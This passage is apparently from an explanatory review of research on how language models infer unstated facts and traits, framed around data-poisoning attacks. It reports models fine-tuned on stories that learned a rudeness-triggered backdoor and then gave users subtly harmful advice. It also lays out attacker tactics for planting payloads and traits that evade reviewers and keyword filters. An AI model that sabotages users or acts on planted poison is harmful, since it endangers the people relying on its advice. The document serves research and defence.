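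Balesni and colleagues repeated their experiment with invented marriages and birthplaces, but put both facts about each couple in the same training document. Llama 3 8B now answered some of the two-hop questions directly. Their explanation is that *e1* and *e3* appear together, so the model can learn a shortcut that predicts the city from Russ's name without using Hay. It is debatable whether this counts as reasoning.

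The effect depended on what else was in the document. Extra details about the couple, such as their heights and hobbies, made little difference. Placing facts about three other couples between the marriage and the birthplace lowered accuracy, and facts about ten other couples reduced it to chance. Even then, the model assigned the correct city a somewhat higher probability than a random one.

The shortcut is a source of error in the research, but an attacker could also use it deliberately. A model might learn the association from pages that mention the Merrow Festival and the dorrin near each other, even if no page states it. However, a reviewer would then find most of the evidence in one place, which splitting the facts was supposed to prevent. Placing the two mentions far apart in a long document would hide them better, but Balesni and colleagues' results suggest that the association would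 weaken with more unrelated facts between them.

### Whether pretraining teaches models to join facts

The models discussed so far learned all of their invented facts through fine-tuning, but someone who poisons web text is targeting pretraining. Facts learned during pretraining might combine more readily. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* by pretraining small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six details, such as a birthday and a university, and named one friend and one enemy. A two-hop question might ask for the birthday of somebody's closest friend.

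The researchers divided the people into two groups. The pretraining data included separate biographies of everyone, but text that combined facts across biographies for only one group. In a typical run, the models correctly answered 97% of single-fact questions about people in the other group, but only about 1% of two-hop questions. None of the nine kinds of extra training text raised this two-hop accuracy appreciably, because the extra text was never about that group. Increasing the model's size from 124 million to 774 million parameters didn't help either.

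For people who did appear in combined text, two-hop accuracy reached 76%. Text that named the intermediate friend left accuracy at about 2%, while text that linked a person directly to the friend's details worked much better. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models had learned associations for particular people rather than a general method of joining facts. To get the same benefit, an attacker would have to publish text that links the trigger directly to the payload, which a filter looking for "A implies C" could catch.

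The models in that experiment were tiny by current standards. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 much larger ones, with 1.3 billion to 8 billion parameters, on one or two trillion tokens of web text. The test, seven short sentences long, gave each model the birth years of three people, then introduced three more, each described only as born in the same year as someone in the first group. The model had to complete a sentence giving the birth year of one of the second three.

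Guessing among the three years would score 33.3%, and almost every model stayed within five percentage points of that. Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did noticeably better, at about 50%. Most of their advantage disappeared when Allen-Zhu mixed 500 tokens of unrelated Wikipedia text into the prompt. Without background text, the models correctly answered a question that required only one of the stated facts at least 99% of the time.

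This test put all the facts in the prompt, so it measures only the joining step and does not directly measure how models use facts stored in their parameters. A model acting on planted documents would have to recall both facts as well as join them, which is unlikely to be easier. However, the test used base models, and Allen-Zhu expects that larger models trained on more data may well learn the skill. One training run at the largest size cost about $100,000, a small fraction of what a leading developer spends.

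### What frontier models could do by 2026

Measurements on leading models are much less reassuring. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, wrote questions that join real but unrelated facts, such as which chemical element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Few web pages would have mentioned both facts together. He also made sure that a model that always gave the most common answer would score below 5%.

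Without written reasoning, GPT-4, released in 2023, correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 31%, and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%. Opus 4 did better than its successor, Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro also answered 34% of questions that needed three facts in sequence, but every model was at or near chance with four. Greenblatt could not switch off Gemini's reasoning by ordinary means, so he used a workaround. He estimated a little under a 10% chance that this greatly inflated its score.

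The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro also depended on filler text. Greenblatt followed each question with the numbers from 1 to 300, which are irrelevant to the answer but give the model more tokens to compute over. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 46% and Opus 4 from 31% to 17%. A deployed model usually processes plenty of other text before it answers, so the higher scores may be closer to what it could do in practice.

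Models were better at combining facts that they could look up independently. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 89% of questions that asked for the sum of two numbers, such as uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Each question names both subjects, so neither lookup depends on the other. An attacker might copy this design by making the payload depend on two planted facts whose subjects both appear in the user's prompt. The model would not need to find a hidden bridge entity, but the attacker would need users to mention both subjects.

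Greenblatt used only facts that the models had learned from pretraining, most of which appear on many pages. His results are most relevant to the Iceland version of the festival attack, where at least half the chain is familiar. They do not show that Gemini 3 Pro could connect the festival to the dorrin. Opus 4's score rose to 52% on a set of better-known facts, which suggests that familiarity still matters in large models, although Gemini 3 Pro's score fell slightly on the same set.

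Language models continue to get better at reasoning without writing out their steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to better prediction of text in pretraining and to some changes in architecture. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). In those tests, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written steps, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed six-minute problems at most. Solving a problem stated in the prompt is a different skill from joining two obscure facts in memory, but it would be risky to assume that the two will not improve together.

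New designs might remove the obstacle more directly. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) describes a training method that brings models close to the two-hop accuracy they achieve with a chain of thought, even on facts learned in fine-tuning. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers more than once. When the bridge entity had never appeared in a two-hop training example, a standard transformer and an ordinary looped one answered almost none of the two-hop questions correctly. Zhang and Chen's own design, which feeds the bridge entity back in as if it were a word in the text, answered nearly all of them.

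That success came when the researchers trained the model to predict only the answers. When they trained it to predict every token, as developers do in pretraining, its accuracy rose and then fell, even though it could still recall both facts. Developers would have to solve that problem before such a design could make ordinary language models much better at joining planted facts.

### When the model writes out the steps

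The strongest evidence against the two-document attack comes from Balesni and colleagues' experiments with invented couples and Karmim and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies. In both, the models knew each fact but could not join them. These experiments most resemble an attack in which the attacker plants both facts. But the failure applies only to models that answer immediately. Balesni and colleagues' four models joined the same facts when they could write out their reasoning before answering.

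Writing out the reasoning removes the difficulty because it puts the bridge entity in the context. Once a model has written that Russ is married to Hay, it only has to recall where Hay was born, which is a one-hop question. It no longer matters which layer stores each fact or whether the two internal forms of "Hay" are compatible. Many assistants and agents now reason in writing by default, so the attack may be more practical against them than the direct-answer results suggest.

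The models in the experiment had help from training data that included two-hop questions about the practice couples, with written reasoning. When Balesni and colleagues removed these examples from Llama 3 8B's training, it became significantly worse at reasoning about the new facts in writing. An attacker who publishes only facts provides no such practice, but this is probably a smaller obstacle with models whose developers have trained them extensively to reason. Opus 4.5, for instance, answered 96.8% of Greenblatt's questions when it could write out its steps, though those questions concerned real facts.

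Written steps can still look innocent to a monitor. A model that has learned the contents of both festival documents might write that the Merrow Festival is on Tolvane and that Tolvane uses the dorrin, then advise the user accordingly. As with the false oven temperature, only someone who knew that a premise was wrong would object. If the payload were a harmful command, the conclusion would be much easier to catch. An attacker who has access to the examples a model learns to reason from could also poison the written steps in those examples.

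## Inferring what no document states

An attacker who splits a rule across two documents still has to state each half. Inductive out-of-context reasoning would remove that requirement, because the model infers a fact or trait from documents that contain only indirect evidence of it.

The City 50337 experiment is one of five that Treutlein and colleagues ran for *Connecting the Dots*. In each, the training documents show the consequences of a hidden value but never the value itself:

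| Task | What each training document shows | What the model must infer |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | The distance or direction between a numbered city and another place | Which real city the number stands for |
| Coins | The result of one flip of a named coin | How biased the coin is |
| Functions | One input and output of a function with a meaningless name | The function's definition |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions are in use |
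| Parity learning | Whether several hidden 0s and 1s add up to an odd or even number | The value of each variable |

After fine-tuning a model, the researchers asked it a different kind of question, which it could answer reliably only if it had worked out the hidden value.

### How a model identified Paris

The researchers assigned numbers to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They compared each with 500 known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that no neighbouring city would reveal the answer. They also added random errors of up to 200 km, in case the model had memorised the true distances. Each numbered city had about 5,000 training examples.

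When the researchers asked which city a number stood for, GPT-3.5 gave the right name 56% of the time. When asked to pick a typical local food from five options, four of them from nearby countries, it gave the right one an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing. This is a two-hop question, but like the Iceland version of the festival attack, it needs only one new fact, because the model already knew what people eat in France.

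A model might guess Paris for any unknown city, so the researchers needed a baseline. Because the original model usually refused to guess, they measured how often a fine-tuned model answered "Paris" across questions about all five numbers. A model that had learned the list of cities but not which number stood for which city would score 20%.

GPT-3.5 did no better than the baseline when the researchers put up to 200 of the training documents in its prompt instead, although a person with a globe could work out the city from a handful of the distances. The fine-tuned model therefore probably linked the number to Paris during training, rather than recalling some distances and working out the city when asked. A reviewer could have shown the original model a large sample of the documents and learned nothing about their effect, at least without letting it reason in writing.

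The other tasks worked to varying degrees. In parity learning, GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing. In the functions task, it could write a definition for most of the simple functions. It could also work backwards from an output to an input, although it was trained only on inputs followed by outputs. The reversal curse did not prevent this, perhaps because the model could already invert simple functions.

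### Where the hints failed

Similar tasks gave very different results. GPT-3.5 defined the function that subtracts 1 about 65% of the time, but showed no sign of being able to define the one that adds 5. It often answered that the function added 1, 2 or 3, so it had learned roughly what the function did but could not state it.

A model's existing knowledge could also outweigh the evidence. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 concluded that it was Istanbul, even when the researchers included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell London from Paris but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city, so the researchers used only very well-known cities in the main experiment. An attacker would face the same problem, since hints about something obscure may lead the model to something related but better known.

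In the coins task, the models had to distinguish a coin that landed on one side 70% of the time from one that did so 80% of the time. Doing this with 90% accuracy takes at least 122 flips. Every model answered 80%, whichever coin it had trained on. But those trained on the 80% coin were more confident, and this difference alone let the researchers correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The models also exaggerated the bias, predicting the more common side over 90% of the time after training on an 80% coin.

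In the mixture task, the model had no name like "City 50337" to attach its conclusion to. GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly but identified the two functions poorly, though still better than the baseline. Models also did poorly at combining two inferred values. When asked for the result of applying one inferred function after another, they beat the baseline by only 6%, even though they had practised this with other functions.

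GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted. Treutlein and colleagues still thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences where safety was at stake, because the inferences would have to be much more complex. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence about current models.

The experiment also used far more text than an attacker would want to, though Treutlein and colleagues did not try to find the minimum. Thousands of pages giving distances to the same unknown place would look suspicious, even though no single distance would.

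### Whether the model infers anything

Some readers of *Connecting the Dots* objected that "reasoning" is too strong a word for these results. On their view, GPT-3.5 already had a concept of Paris and could answer questions about it, so fine-tuning only had to connect the name "City 50337" to that concept. At first, the name activated no concept in particular. Each training example slightly strengthened its connection to whatever helped to predict the distances, until the name reliably activated the concept of Paris.

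This account of what changes inside the network is plausible, but it makes the process sound more automatic than it was. The models learned to predict their training data much more reliably than they learned to answer questions about the hidden value. If one new connection were enough for both, a model that predicted the outputs of two functions almost perfectly should also have been able to identify the functions.

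The objection matters little to a defender who screens training data. No document about City 50337 has to contain the word "Paris", whether the model inferred that the city is Paris or only learned to associate the number with Paris.

The objection matters more for what an attacker can plant. If training can only connect a cue to something the model can already represent, hints could never plant an unfamiliar password or web address. An attacker could still plant many other things. GPT-3.5 defined a function that adds 883, which was probably rare in its earlier training data but easy for it to represent. A model can also represent a dishonest adviser or a political extremist, because its training data describes so many of them. Traits like these are probably easier to plant through hints than specific commands are.

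### Sabotage by characters in stories

Fiction can hint at a trait. For *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person asks another for advice. In most of them, both people are polite and the advice is good. In the sabotage stories, the person asking suddenly insults the helper, who stays calm and friendly but starts giving subtly harmful advice. All the characters are human, and the insults never mention machines. Each training example was a request for a story, followed by the story.

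The researchers then had another copy of GPT-4.1 play a user who wanted advice on subjects the stories did not cover, such as insulin doses and mortgage payments. When 100 of the 6,000 stories (1.7%) were sabotage stories, the fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations in which the user became rude and in none in which the user stayed polite. A model trained only on the harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users, and the original GPT-4.1 did so in 0.3%.

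This is a backdoor with rudeness as the trigger. No story stated that an AI assistant behaves this way, so the model had to transfer the behaviour from human characters to its own conversations. In one example, the model gave careful advice about a circuit breaker that kept tripping. After the user insulted the model, it recommended bypassing the breaker.

A second test makes the 16% figure less convincing. A model that drops its earlier safe advice after an insult might be accommodating a user who seems to dislike that advice, rather than sabotaging them. The researchers therefore wrote fixed messages in which the insult was unrelated to the advice. In one, the user mentions an eight-month-old son, later insults the model's writing style, and then asks whether to put banana or honey in the boy's oatmeal. Honey can give infants botulism. On four such questions, the GPT-4.1 models trained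 with 100 sabotage stories almost never recommended the dangerous option, while those trained with 2,000 did so in 8.4% to 64.4% of cases, depending on the question.

The researchers repeated both tests with Kimi-K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model. After training with 100 sabotage stories, it gave harmful advice in 18.6% of conversations with rude users, and recommended the dangerous option in 3.2% to 21.5% of cases on the fixed questions. These results support the idea that a small number of stories can be enough to cause the behaviour. But Kimi's results are harder to interpret, because a version trained only on harmless stories recommended the dangerous option to rude users 12.6% of the time on one question. With 2,000 sabotage stories, the behaviour also appeared in conversations with polite users, at rates of 2.8% to 9.6%.

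The poison is also partly visible, because every sabotage story contains the bad advice and a reader who knows the subject could recognise it. But a fictional human gives the advice, and fictional characters often behave badly after an insult, so the story can pass as ordinary fiction.

### A preference shown only in body language

Another experiment in *Story Imprinting* comes closer to leaving the trait unstated. The helpers in these stories assist with spreadsheets or comfort somebody in distress, and they do both well. They never say which they prefer, but the narration hints at it. When somebody mentions a spreadsheet, a helper might reach for the keyboard at once or pause mid-keystroke. The researchers had two language models screen the stories and discarded any in which either model found that the narration named a preference.

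The researchers fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on 4,000 stories of one kind or the other, then asked it to choose between pairs of tasks. They also trained a version on stories with neutral narration. The average probability of choosing the spreadsheet task was:

| Training stories | Spreadsheets over emotional support | Logic over comforting books and films |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 38% |
| Neutral narration | 43% | 36% |
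| Helper seems to like spreadsheets | 66% | 61% |
| Helper seems to dislike spreadsheets | 16% | 32% |

The last column covers tasks that never appeared in the stories, so the models had learned something broader than a preference for spreadsheets. The effect also appeared when Latin and botany replaced spreadsheets and emotional support. The results for GPT-4.1 were less clear. Stories about helpers who liked spreadsheets raised its preference for spreadsheets from 24% to 67%, but even neutral stories made it substantially less likely to choose spreadsheets.

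A reviewer would find it very hard to object to body language like this. However, the hints were present throughout the training data, not in 1.7% of it, and they changed the answer to a harmless question. The test measured a stated preference, as a choice between A and B, so it does not show that such hints could make an agent do a job badly.

### Which characters a model takes after

Berglund and colleagues noted that a model may learn facts about itself without realizing that it is their subject, like an amnesiac Brad Pitt reading about Brad Pitt. Stories seem to avoid this problem, since models took on traits even from characters who were not AIs. *Story Imprinting* reports that, in preliminary experiments, stories about AIs were not significantly more effective than stories about humans.

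The model picked up a character's habit more often when the character resembled the assistant. The researchers trained Kimi-K2.6 on equal numbers of stories about helpful, polite characters and dismissive ones. When told not to do something, one type began talking about bees and the other about crows. The researchers also swapped the animals, in case one was easier to learn. The model showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%.

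Less obvious similarities also had an effect. In another set of stories, two groups of helpers differed only in the university named on their mugs and sweatshirts. GPT-4.1 adopted the habit of the helpers from elite universities in 49.6% of conversations, and the habit of the others in 21.7%. An attacker would therefore do better to write about a courteous expert with a hidden flaw than about an obvious villain.

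It is less clear whether such stories would work in a pretraining corpus. Simple triggered behaviours survived when the researchers mixed the stories with ordinary chatbot conversations. But when they trained a base model on the competing types of character, diluting the stories with pretraining-like text substantially weakened the effect. For now, the stories look more dangerous in a fine-tuning dataset, where they can make up a larger share of the text.

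### Political views from answers about economics

In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) used data that, unlike the stories, show nobody behaving badly. They wrote 200 questions about economics and had Claude Opus 4 answer each from a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced position. They told it not to mention parties or politicians, and its answers are dry and academic. All the datasets passed OpenAI's moderation checks for fine-tuning data.

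The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on one set of answers at a time and asked it about subjects such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. Another model scored the political position of each reply from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For each prompt, the shift was:

shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before

Training on the right-leaning answers produced an average shift of −0.186 on subjects other than economics, and training on the left-leaning answers produced a shift of +0.168. Some replies were much more extreme than anything in the training data. The right-leaning model generated the claim that racial disparities come mainly from differences in skills and preferences, and the left-leaning model generated the claim that redistributing power usually takes violence or the threat of it. On a poster about the work, Graham and colleagues report that one model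 gave an extreme answer to a very benign prompt 28% of the time.

More ordinary data had similar effects. Training on 62 practical questions about business and finance produced about three-quarters of the shift in either direction. Fifty answers about workplace policy moved the model almost as far left as the left-leaning economics did. A company could easily fine-tune a model on such material without intending to change its politics.

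A model can pick up a hint from the tone of its training data alone. The researchers rewrote accurate answers about food safety in the voice of a wellness magazine, keeping the content the same, so a fact-checker would have approved every answer in the dataset. The resulting model became more receptive to pseudoscience, and its score for pushing back when users expressed dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58.

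The researchers also put five of the training answers in the original GPT-4.1's prompt to see whether it would change in the same way. On economics, this reproduced most of the shift. On other subjects, the right-leaning examples had little effect, and fine-tuning moved the model further than prompting did in both directions. As with the distances to City 50337, someone who tested a sample of the data in a prompt would have underestimated the effect of training on it.

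There are several reasons not to read these results as simple conversion to an ideology:

- Even the balanced answers moved GPT-4.1 to the right, so part of the right-leaning model's shift may come from training on economics at all.
- On prompts designed to draw out extreme left-wing views, the right-leaning model's score for extremity rose from 0.11 to 0.31. It may have lost some of its general restraint as well as moving right.
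- On OpinionsQA, an existing test of political opinions, the changes were small. The score went from 0.05 to 0.01 after right-leaning training and to 0.07 after left-leaning training.
- Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open model, shifted by only −0.04 and +0.09.

Graham and colleagues think the models adopt a persona suggested by the data, along with that persona's politics, but they do not know the mechanism. One odd result suggests that word association also plays a part. Models trained on right-leaning economics became somewhat more likely to choose "right" in questions about which way to turn, and those trained on left-leaning economics became less likely to.

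Mixing in an equal amount of general assistant data reduced the shifts, but unevenly. The left-leaning model kept about half its shift and still differed significantly from the original on all ten groups of subjects, while the right-leaning model differed significantly on only two.

This kind of poisoning has no trigger, so it affects every user, and a developer could notice it by testing the model's politics. The attacker can push the model in a general direction but can't choose what it will say.

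### A prediction that failed

Some associations that seem obvious to a person do not carry over. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name a favourite sports team. One was trained on 98 examples naming teams from coastal US states, the other on 99 examples naming teams from the South. Terry predicted that the first would become more liberal and the second more conservative, then tested both on nine political questions chosen in advance.

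This was a null result. The two models answered most questions similarly, and neither leaned clearly left or right. Both differed from the original model, but not in a consistent political direction. For example, both became more supportive of gun rights and of abortion.

Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to express opinions, since the original model usually denied having any. They may also have become less coherent, as they sometimes contradicted themselves or produced nonsense when asked to explain their more radical answers. Comparing the two models was useful because a study that had trained only the southern one might have reported its changed views as a political effect of the data.

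The null result is hard to reconcile with one of Graham and colleagues' experiments, in which training on 100 conversations about music moved GPT-4.1 politically right when they favoured country and left when they favoured genres such as pop and hip-hop. The difference may come from the model or the training settings. It may also matter that the music answers were written in full, while Terry's consisted only of a team's name, which gives much less evidence about what sort of person is speaking. If that is the reason, an attacker would need text that suggests what the speaker is like, and could not rely on bare facts that happen to correlate with the desired trait.

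### Poison that does not depend on meaning

All of these experiments rely on what the text means to the model. *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) used a different method to teach models something absent from the training data. The researchers wanted to let the owner of a dataset find out whether somebody had trained a model on it. The owner plants a secret, then checks whether the model has learned it.

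The secret is a prompt of random tokens paired with a random response, and neither appears in the corpus as such. The method depends on the fact that every training passage changes a model's parameters in a particular direction, given by its gradient. The researchers calculated the direction in which the secret itself would push a model, then searched for other text that would push it in nearly the same direction. They did this by maximising:

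cos(*g*(secret), *g*(poison))

Here *g* is the gradient, and the cosine is 1 when the two directions match exactly. Training on enough of this text has some of the effect of training on the secret.

The researchers pretrained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, with the poison making up less than 0.005% of the tokens. To detect the secret, they checked how often the correct response tokens were among the model's 20 most likely tokens. For the largest model, the probability of getting that many matches by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. The models' scores on standard benchmarks did not change significantly. However, a token can be in the top 20 without the model ever producing it, so this test is easier to pass than one that requires a working payload.

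In principle, this method removes the main limit on planting content through hints, because the secret can be any sequence of tokens, even one the model has no concept of. An attacker might use it to plant a web address or command. But the attacker would need to know the developer's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, and have a similar model on which to calculate the gradients. Poison made with one size of model did work on other sizes, though all the models shared a tokenizer and a similar design.

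The resulting text is also gibberish, made up of sentence fragments, stray names and punctuation. An off-the-shelf quality classifier rated every poisoned passage as low quality, so a developer could have removed them all with a routine filter. Such a filter would not remove Graham and colleagues' economics answers.

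## What changes inside the network

Training on a document adjusts parameters that the model also uses for many other prompts, so the document can change answers to questions that share no words with it. Researchers have studied how this leads to out-of-context reasoning by proving results about very small models and altering the internals of larger ones.

### A model small enough to analyse

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, studied a simplified version of the problem with people, cities and languages. Each training example consists of a person, a relation ("lives in" or "speaks") and an answer. Everyone in a given city speaks the same language, but no example states this rule. The training data gives both the city and the language for some people, and only the city for the rest. The model is then tested on the missing languages.

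Suppose Alice and Raul live in Paris, and Emi and Tom live in Tokyo. The model learns that Alice speaks French and Emi speaks Japanese, but it is never trained on which language Raul or Tom speaks.

The model has a single layer of attention, the part of a transformer that gathers information from the words in a prompt. Attention uses four matrices, or grids of adjustable numbers:

- The query and key matrices determine how much weight each word in the prompt receives.
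- The value matrix turns each word into a list of numbers, called a hidden vector.
- The output matrix turns the hidden vectors into a score for each possible answer.

For their main proof, Huang and colleagues fixed the attention so that the person and the relation always count equally. Multiplying the output and value matrices then gives a table *W* with a row for each answer and a column for each word, and the model scores an answer by adding two entries:

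score(answer) = *W*(answer, person) + *W*(answer, relation)

They compared two ways of training this model. One trains the output and value matrices separately, as real transformers do. The other trains their product *W* directly, a common simplification in theoretical work. In the example, the two methods lead to the same table except in Raul's and Tom's columns:

| Answer | Alice | Raul (separate matrices) | Raul (single matrix) | "lives in" | "speaks" |
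|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | −½ |
| Tokyo | −½ | −½ | −½ | ½ | −½ |
| French | ½ | ½ | 0 | −½ | ½ |
| Japanese | −½ | −½ | 0 | −½ | ½ |

Emi's and Tom's columns are the same with the signs reversed. For "Raul speaks", the model with separate matrices gives French a score of ½ + ½ = 1 and Japanese a score of −½ + ½ = 0, so it answers French. The model with a single matrix gives both languages ½, so it can only guess between them.

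### Why separate matrices generalise

Both models fit the training data perfectly, and with long enough hidden vectors, they can represent the same set of tables. The difference comes from gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce error. Many tables fit the data, and gradient descent tends towards one that gets every training answer right by a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights. The measure of size depends on which matrices gradient descent is adjusting.

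With a single matrix, gradient descent minimises the Frobenius norm, and therefore the sum of the squared entries. No training example requires Raul's French and Japanese entries to differ, so leaving both at zero keeps this sum lowest. In the example, the squares add up to 5, and filling in the missing entries for Raul and Tom would raise the total to 6.

With separate matrices, gradient descent keeps the entries of both factors small, which amounts to minimising the nuclear norm of their product. This norm is the sum of the table's singular values, which measure how much each independent pattern contributes to the table. If Raul's column matches Alice's, a single pattern describes all four people, with its signs reversed for Emi and Tom. Filling in the missing entries therefore lowers the norm from √5 + √2 ≈ 3.65 to 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41.

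The value matrix has to map Raul to a hidden vector that the output matrix turns into "Paris". Alice already has such a vector, and the output matrix also turns hers into "French". Reusing Alice's vector takes less weight than creating one that leads only to "Paris", so the model also links Raul to "French".

Huang and colleagues tested this with 80 people and 20 cities, giving the language of only one in four residents. Both models learned the training data, but only the one with separate matrices predicted the missing languages. They also proved a lower bound on how far the correct answer leads any other:

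margin ≥ min(√(*m*<sub>train</sub> / *m*<sub>test</sub>), 1)

Here *m*<sub>train</sub> is the number of residents per city whose language appears in training, and *m*<sub>test</sub> is the number whose language does not. If each city has one resident of the first kind and three of the second, the bound is about 0.58. With one and a hundred, it is 0.1, which is still enough for the right answer to rank first. But the bound applies to an idealised model after very long training. For the case where the attention can also change, Huang and colleagues proved only that the single-matrix model fails.

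### Associations without a reason

The mathematics would work the same way even if people in Paris did not tend to speak French. If Alice lived in Paris and programmed in Java, the same process would lead the model to infer that Raul programs in Java too. Huang and colleagues therefore argue that useful generalisation and some false answers after fine-tuning have the same cause.

They tested this on five language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 100 invented people in five groups. Everyone in a group shared two facts. The models learned the first fact about everybody and the second about only four people in each group, then had to supply the second for the other 80. The scores below show the average position of the correct answer among ten candidates, where 0 means first:

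| Model | City → real language | City → wrong language | Country → programming language | Profession → disliked colour | Sport → music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

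Five of the ten candidates were of the right type, such as languages, so a model that had learned only the type and guessed would average 2. By that standard, the models learned most of the arbitrary associations to some degree, but several were weak and Qwen-2-7B failed on two. The researchers also reported each model's best result across several learning rates, which makes the scores look better. All five models did best with the real languages, where the new facts agreed with what they had already learned.

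A poisoner therefore doesn't need any document that connects the target with the payload. For example, web pages could describe several invented assistants that come from the same company and share a bad habit, while another page mentions only that the target assistant comes from that company. The model may then infer that the target has the habit, and a filter that searches for the target's name near a description of the habit would find nothing.

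The pages about the other assistants would still describe the habit openly. The attacker also can't be sure the model will treat the company as the relevant similarity, especially if it already knows a lot about the target. These experiments tested whether a model could name a colour or a kind of music, which is much easier than getting an assistant to adopt a habit that its post-training discourages.

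### A constant push in one direction

Treutlein and colleagues' inductive experiments may have a simpler explanation. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B. They also trained the model to consistently choose either risky or safe options, then asked it to describe its attitude to risk.

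They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original parameters unchanged and training a small add-on. They then examined what a single-layer add-on contributed to the network's internal activity, both on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The contributions almost always lay along the same line, so the add-on behaved much like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to a model's activity to push it towards some concept.

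To test whether this direction was responsible, the researchers extracted it and added it to the original model without the rest of the add-on. This also produced out-of-context reasoning, though less reliably. A steering vector trained from scratch did as well as the add-on or better on the risk, city and function tasks. For cities and functions, they added the same vector each time, and only where the invented name appeared.

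A push like this can affect prompts that share no words with the training data because many parts of the network already use the concept. When the researchers translated one of the "safe" directions into the words it promoted most, they found "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages. A model pushed towards caution will choose safer gambles and also describe itself as cautious.

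This partly supports the objection to *Connecting the Dots* that fine-tuning only connects a new name to an old concept. The obvious way to make that connection is to subtract the network's activity for the codename from its activity for "London", and add the difference wherever the codename appears. Vectors made this way worked in early layers. But the learned vectors usually looked very different from them, and also differed between repeated runs of the same function task, so many internal changes can apparently have the same effect.

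Wang, Engels and colleagues also trained a backdoor that made the model take risks only when a trigger was present. A vector added to every prompt, with or without the trigger, produced the right behaviour almost every time on new prompts of the same kind, although they had expected the backdoor to need a change that depended on the trigger. They tentatively suggest that the original model's attention already responds to the trigger, and that the vector turns this response into risky choices. The backdoor stopped working when they restored the original attention queries at the last word of the prompt. The model could not report that it had a backdoor, so this was not a success for out-of-context reasoning.

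*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to models trained to write insecure code or to manipulate a user into saying a particular word. A single trained vector made the insecure-code model describe its behavior correctly in 87% of answers, compared with 85% for the smallest possible LoRA adapter. The directions for risk-taking and insecure code were almost unrelated, and neither worked well on the other task, so a defender could not count on different kinds of poisoning producing the same change inside the network.

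The steering account covers traits and the identities of unknown things, but none of these experiments required a model to combine two new facts. Each training set also taught essentially one thing. A single direction can make a model cautious or make it treat a codename as London, but it is hard to see how it could store hundreds of unrelated birthplaces.

### Components that read out new facts

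In *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) studied facts that differ from person to person, such as where someone lives. After they fine-tuned OLMo-7B on a statement that John Doe lives in Tokyo, the model could infer that people in his city speak Japanese. They attribute this to three groups of components. Informative components store the new link between John Doe and Tokyo, upstream components process the prompt and look up the link, and downstream components map Tokyo to Japanese. Only the informative components have to change during fine-tuning, because pretraining has already built the others.

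This account covers two-hop questions only when they join a new fact to a familiar one. The new fact can come first, as with John Doe's home, or second, as when the model learns that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and then has to name the mayor of the city that contains the Sensoji temple.

Feng and colleagues estimated each component's role from the effect of swapping its parameters or output between the original and fine-tuned models. New facts that came first depended mainly on early and middle layers, and those that came second on late layers. To confirm this, the researchers prevented some layers from changing during fine-tuning. The table shows the average position of the correct two-hop answer in a list of options, where 0 is again the best score:

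| Layers kept fixed | New fact comes first | New fact comes second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no training) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

The model recalled the new facts themselves perfectly unless all the layers were fixed. It normally stores each fact in both places, and where a fact is stored determines what the model can do with it.

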